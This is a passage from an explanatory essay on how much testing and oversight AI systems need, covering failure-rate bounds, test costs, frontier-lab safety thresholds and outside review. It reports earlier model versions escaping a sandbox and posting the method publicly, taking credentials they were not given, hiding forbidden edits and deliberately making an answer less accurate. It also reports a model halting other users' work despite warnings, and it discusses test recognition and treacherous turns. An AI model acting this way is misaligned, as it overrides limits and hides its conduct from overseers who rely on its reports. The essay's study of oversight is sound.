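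Waymo had not driven enough road miles to show a low death rate before it removed its backup drivers, so it had to rely on other evidence. Most of the miles that now support its safety record were driven after that. The Office of Senator Markey later argued in a report that a driverless car needs far more rigorous remote-assistance safeguards than one with a person behind the wheel.

### What restarts the count

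A clean record applies only to the system that produced it. A new model version may fail in cases that the old one handled well, so an organisation can't simply add the two records together. If a company replaces its model after every 1,000 decisions, no version's own record can show a failure rate below 0.3%. Repairing a fault also restarts the count, since the repair changes the system.

New users can have the same effect without any change to the software. Nolla's system doesn't treat severe acne, and extending it to those patients would expose it to cases that its first 600 patients didn't represent. A new tool can matter even more. If an agent can only draft emails, thousands of runs without a failure don't show what it will do once it can send them.

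Organisations have good reasons not to repeat all their testing after each update, because most updates leave most behaviour unchanged. But it is hard to know which updates do. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warns of "scope creep" in Utah, where a vendor could change an approved tool significantly without the scrutiny it first received, TechTarget reports. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), offers some protection by requiring all parties to approve changes to the company's proposal and safety protocol in writing. But an update that altered the system's decisions while leaving the written protocol unchanged might not need such approval.

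### The price of testing agents

Each trial also takes more computing as agents take on longer tasks. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares how long tasks take people with how much computing agents need to complete them. It covers 78 of the institute's cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. Agents use thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute, millions on tasks that take an hour and billions on tasks that take a week.

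AISI also fitted a curve to the data, in which the number of tokens is proportional to the time a human takes, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task ten times as long would then need five to ten times as many tokens. The rounded figures for an hour and a week rise faster than the curve, so they are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, 300 runs of a task that takes three million tokens would cost $1,800. For a task that takes a billion tokens, 300 runs would cost $600,000. The 3,000 runs needed to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 would cost $6 million. Someone would also have to judge the results. The effects of longer tasks and stricter bounds multiply, so on the fitted curve, testing tasks ten times as long against a bound ten times as strict takes 50 to 100 times as much computing.

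Stopping each run early to save money can hide what an agent is able to do. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks only when they could use at least ten million tokens. In a longer exercise that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the length of cybersecurity task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about two hours to 14 hours.

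The token budget matters when testing whether an agent can do something dangerous. If an agent tries 300 times to break into a network, with a budget of one million tokens per attempt, and fails every time, its success rate at that budget is probably below 1%. An attacker who can use 50 times as many tokens may do far better. Newer models also tend to gain more from a larger budget, so a budget that was large enough for testing last year's model may be too small for this year's.

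More computing doesn't always change the result. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget at which results stop rising, and to predict the results of large runs from smaller ones. If either works, each trial would need less computing, but the number of trials would stay the same.

### Models that recognise tests

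A model may be able to tell a test from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Newer models may well do better.

Recognising a test doesn't mean that a model behaves differently in one. But if it does, the tests it recognises provide no evidence about its behaviour in use:

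**upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ (number of clean trials × share of tests that the model doesn't recognise)**

If a model recognised 90% of 300 tests as tests and behaved well in all of those, however it would act in deployment, only the other 30 would be informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 1% to 10%. If it recognised every test, running more wouldn't help. The developer usually doesn't know what share of tests a model recognises, so this problem is harder to correct for than a reviewer who misses errors.

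Claude Sonnet 4.5's good score on blackmail tests was misleading in a similar way, because its training had included scenarios like those in the tests. Reviewing samples of real use avoids both problems, but by the time a reviewer finds a failure, it has already affected someone.

### What can replace some of the trials

The rule of three assumes that nothing is known about a system except its test record. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, raises this objection to Kalra and Paddock. Nobody would build a car without taking many precautions, the contributor argues, so it is more realistic to ask how far test driving raises the confidence that engineers already have.

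Suppose engineers are 90% sure, from the design and earlier tests, that a system fails at most once in 10,000 cases. They assign the other 10% to a serious design fault that would make it fail once in 100. After 300 clean trials, Bayes' rule raises their confidence in the lower failure rate to at least 99.4%. The rule of three alone would require 30,000 clean trials to support the same bound.

That saving depends on which faults the engineers considered. If the possible fault would instead cause one failure in 1,000 cases, a faulty system would pass all 300 trials 74% of the time, so 300 clean trials raise the engineers' confidence only to about 92%. The same contributor warns that people still claim great levels of safety on seriously inadequate evidence, and a generous starting assumption makes this easy. With a language model, engineers usually can't justify the starting figure from the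 design, because the model's behavior came from training rather than from an engineer.

Targeted tests can reduce the number of trials even further when the dangerous cases are known. Suppose a driving system can fail only when a pedestrian steps out at night, and such encounters occur on one trip in 1,000. A developer can stage 300 of them. If the system handles them all without failure, its failure rate in those encounters is below about 1%, which makes it less than one in 100,000 over all trips. Establishing the same limit with random trips would take 300,000 trials. This holds only if the staged encounters resemble real ones and no other situation is dangerous.

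Some failures need no trials because the system can't cause them. Nolla's software can only choose from preapproved topical treatments. As long as that restriction works, nobody has to count failure-free cases to rule out an overdose of tablets. If a later version could prescribe tablets, Utah would need evidence about them from the first patient onwards.

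## Why a more capable system may need more scrutiny

Knowing how often a system fails isn't enough to decide which of its decisions people should review, because some failures do much more harm than others. A simple inspection rule takes both into account. A review is worth its price if:

**failure probability × harm × chance that review catches the failure > cost of review**

A more reliable system can need more review if a company trusts it with decisions where failures cost more. Suppose a review costs $50 and catches 80% of failures. A system that approves small refunds might have a 1% chance of making a $1,000 mistake on each decision. Reviewing a decision would then prevent $8 of harm on average, which doesn't justify the $50. A later system might be ten times as reliable, failing only 0.1% of the time, but control payments where a failure costs $1 million. Each review would then prevent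 $800 of harm on average, so the company should pay for it.

With $1 million at stake, review is worthwhile until the failure rate drops below one in 16,000. Because reviewers miss a fifth of failures, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 60,000 reviews without finding a failure, at a cost of $3 million. Whether review is worthwhile also depends on how attentive the reviewers are. If they caught only 5% of failures, like Anthropic's testers late in a session, each review would prevent $50 of harm on average, just enough to cover its cost.

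The rule assumes that people review a decision before it takes effect, and it doesn't account for what they learn from the review. Even where the rule recommends skipping reviews, the company needs to check some decisions at random to find out whether the failure rate is still 1%.

### Anthropic's best-aligned and riskiest model

Anthropic faced a similar situation in 2026 with a real model, Claude Mythos Preview. In the model's system card, which reports test results, the company called it "the best-aligned model that we have released to date", meaning it came closest to behaving as Anthropic intended. But Anthropic also thought the model probably posed "the greatest alignment-related risk" of any the company had released.

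Anthropic compares the model to an expert mountain guide. An expert may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in more danger, because people hire experts for harder climbs in more remote places. Similarly, suppose a new model fails a tenth as often per task as its predecessor, but people give it five times as many tasks and the average failure does ten times as much harm. The total expected harm is then five times as high.

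The company gives three reasons why greater capability raises the risk. A more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves, it often works in ways that are harder for an ordinary user to follow, and people are tempted to supervise it less. A review is also less likely to catch a failure when the work is harder to follow, so by the inspection rule each review is worth less, even though more harm gets through. Adding reviews of the same kind may not help much, and the company may need to spend more on making each review effective.

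Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) puts the model's overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". It concludes that safeguards must improve at an accelerating pace to keep risk low as capabilities grow. This conclusion is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it concerns the quality of the safeguards, not their cost. Quality can improve while cost falls, as it did when Anthropic switched from classifiers to probes.

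### Capability widens the possible harm

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show how quickly a model's capacity for harm can grow. The company gave its models crashes that an earlier model had found in the Firefox 147 web browser and asked them to turn one into a working attack. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences. In earlier work, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so very reliably, though nearly all its successes used the same two bugs. It still did better than earlier models after Anthropic removed those bugs.

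Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network, a task they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a simulation of industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (an isolated computing environment).

A dangerous ability does harm only if the system has a chance to use it. A model that can approve refunds of up to $1,000 can't lose $1 million on one refund, however capable it is. This is the main weakness of the argument that more capable systems need more scrutiny, but it applies only while the limit holds. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview sometimes got around limits while trying to finish a task. Some searched the memory of running programs and obtained passwords or keys that Anthropic had chosen not to give them. Another used a tool meant only for editing files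 to run commands.

In one test, a simulated user told an earlier version of the model to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did so, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Anthropic points out that the model did not reach its own weights (the numbers that make up a model), which it would have needed to operate independently.

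The argument is therefore strongest when software enforces the limits and the system is good at attacking software. The people who maintain those limits then have to keep up with the system's abilities, even if its assigned job never changes.

### Trust brings harder and less supervised work

People also give different work to a more reliable system. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged each session and counted it as a success only if the agent clearly completed the user's tasks without needing correction.

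The failure rate on these tasks fell from 74% to 24%. If staff now delegate three times as many of them, about as many will fail as before. The harm could still be greater if the tasks are more important. In one case, an engineer gave Claude access to a computing cluster where tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing. Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that Anthropic would normally have expected to take two to three days.

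That kind of access can also cause problems. A researcher asked an earlier version of Mythos Preview to stop one evaluation that was no longer producing useful results. Despite specific warnings to be careful, the model stopped all similar evaluations that other users were running. If the model had only been able to suggest a command, someone would have had a chance to notice the mistake.

The extra work also competes for reviewers' time. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but someone still has to review the code, and human code review has become a bottleneck at the company.

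This argument depends on what people choose to delegate. A company could use a better system for the same tasks and spend less on checking them. But companies buy better systems largely to do more with them, and the benefits of delegation create pressure to relax review. Anthropic says it doesn't yet trust Claude with any critical part of its research without human review or similar checks, and considers this a moderate safeguard against a model that deliberately does poor safety research. It expects the safeguard to weaken as models become more reliable.

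### Good behaviour while people are watching

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a possibility he called the "treacherous turn". A system whose aims differ from its overseers' might behave well while they can still correct it, and stop once they can't. Its good record under oversight would then be weak evidence of how it would act without oversight.

The value of a clean record depends on how well a deceptive system could hide. Overseers might, for example, see a 10% chance that a system is deceptive and assume that an honest one would never fail. If a deceptive system would give itself away once in every 1,000 reviews on average, it would have only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 of them, so a clean record of that length would lower the chance of deception from 10% to about 0.5%. If it would slip only once in 100,000 reviews, the same record would lower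 the chance only to 9.7%. If it would never slip, the chance would stay at 10% after any number of reviews.

Some of the abilities this would require have begun to appear. In 2025, researchers found that leading models could often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and that training a model to cheat on coding problems could make it more deceptive. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models as very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

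In 2026, Anthropic reported that earlier versions of Mythos Preview had, in rare cases, tried to hide actions that they appeared to recognise as forbidden. One version came across the exact answer to an estimation problem by a prohibited method. It then worked on the problem independently, but reasoned that its final answer shouldn't be too accurate. Another found a way to edit files without permission and kept its edits out of the change history. During these episodes, Anthropic detected activity inside the models associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion.

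Such cases made up less than 0.001% of interactions in internal testing. Anthropic found no clear case in the final version and believes the earlier versions were trying to complete their tasks rather than pursuing a hidden goal. A treacherous turn would require a lasting aim that the system hid across many situations. The evidence therefore shows some of the necessary abilities and occasional deception, but no treacherous turn.

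A system's general ability matters because a well-hidden aim would leave little evidence. For models up to Opus 4.6, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a deceptive model could have stayed hidden without earlier failures giving a warning. It gives this argument less weight for Mythos Preview, because the jump in ability was larger than between previous releases. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview would not attempt the kinds of sabotage the company had considered, less than it had for earlier models.

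A clean record can therefore provide less assurance as a system improves. Developers can partly compensate by examining the system's internal activity and using records of real work, as Anthropic did, but both methods add to the cost of testing.

### Duties that begin at a threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy generally add safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of capability. Under such rules, the cost of oversight can rise before a system has caused any harm.

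One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company meets it if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. In the second case, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

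On 9 November 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day, it stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The statements are compatible because the first concerns only one model.

The policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do at this point:

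- **Monitoring:** record critical AI development work and use AI to search it for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems.
- **Testing:** assess models' alignment systematically, and become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined.
- **Reporting:** describe its progress and findings in risk reports, subject to external review.

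Anthropic also plans ambitious security research. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but the company doesn't commit to adopting them on its own.

Deciding whether a threshold has been reached takes work too. In August, Anthropic reported that, judging by leading indicators, the acceleration was less than a factor of two. METR, the independent evaluator, calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in a private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*,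 concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed it.

Waiting for firmer evidence risks acting too late. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. Acting on a forecast avoids that delay, but if the forecast is wrong, the extra spending may begin too early.

### What outside review costs

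A developer has reasons to judge its own models leniently, so outside review can provide assurance that internal testing can't. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an unusually detailed example. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks on it, examining internal data and holding about 15 interviews.

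That comes to roughly 1,100 hours, or about $95,000 at Mercor's average rate of $86 an hour for experts. This estimate leaves out the time Anthropic's staff spent answering questions and providing data. METR took no payment from Anthropic, so a calculation based on the developer's spending would exclude most of this cost.

Even this much work left considerable uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated that improvement on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public has to take more on trust than METR's researchers did.

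Other reviews were less extensive. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. Reviewers who rely only on a developer's report can find gaps in its argument but are less likely to find facts that the developer left out.

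Reviewers have many arguments to check. Anthropic's August report lists eight main claims in its section on misalignment alone. They include the claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the company has considered enough kinds of threat. An outside reviewer can also create more work for the developer. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of problems with a staff survey's size and wording.

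Tests can also become too easy. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Finding that limit through testing alone would have required more hard tasks. If an expert took 40 hours to complete each new task once to establish its difficulty, another 38 would require 1,520 hours, worth about $131,000 at the same rate. Designing the tasks would take additional time.

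For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. It ran only a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. This saves the evaluator work, but makes the result depend more on what the developer discloses. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure.

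### What could keep the cost down

Better alignment, tighter limits on access and more capable automated overseers could offset the need for more scrutiny. The table shows how each would change the earlier case, in which a failure has a 0.1% chance of happening and costs $1 million. It assumes that human reviewers still catch 80% of the failures that reach them.

| Change | Harm that a $50 human review prevents on average | Worth reviewing? |
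|---|---|---|
| No change | $800 | Yes |
| Failure rate falls to 0.001% | $8 | No |
| Access limits cap the harm at $20,000 | $16 | No |
| Automated check first catches a third of failures | $533 | Yes |
| Automated check first catches 95% of failures | $40 | No |

There is good evidence that better training can make failures rarer. All the severe incidents Anthropic observed with Mythos Preview involved versions that predated some of its most effective training changes. But alignment doesn't necessarily improve with every release. Anthropic found that the later Mythos 5 scored slightly worse than Mythos Preview in tests of its behaviour. With $1 million at stake, review also remains worthwhile until the failure rate falls from one in 1,000 to below one in 16,000, and someone has to demonstrate that drop.

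Limits on access can reduce harm even if nobody knows how often the model fails. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview to only a small group of outside customers, and urged them not to use it where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse. It also limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, which would make stealing a model's weights slower and easier to detect. These measures reduce review work but restrict what people can do with the model.

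The limits also need checking. Sandboxing and classifiers that block risky actions are two safeguards on Mythos Preview's most independent work, and Anthropic thought the model could probably bypass at least one of them. Anthropic also assessed six possible routes to serious harm and rated every safeguard as weak or moderate, so it relies on several together.

More capable models may offer the best chance of making oversight cheaper. Anthropic examined past bugs that had caused incidents on Claude.ai and estimated that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of them before release. The company's existing process had missed these bugs, so catching even a third would be useful. By the inspection rule, a $1 automated check with that success rate would be worth running even on the refund decisions, where it would prevent $3.33 of harm on average. However, the estimate does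 not include how many false alarms the reviewer would raise.

AI systems can also help develop new oversight methods. In another Anthropic experiment, AI agents looked for ways a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weaker supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, with 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

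In three of the four games that Engels and colleagues studied, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did, which also supports using better models as overseers. But a company's most capable model may have to be overseen by a weaker one. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, the automated reviewer checking its code changes was based on Opus 4.6.

Using the strongest model as the overseer would close that gap but create a different problem. Anthropic increasingly uses Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in its own sandboxes, and acknowledges that this works only if the model doesn't deliberately hold back. The company could test the model by planting known weaknesses, but a model that recognised the test could report the planted weaknesses and leave out others.
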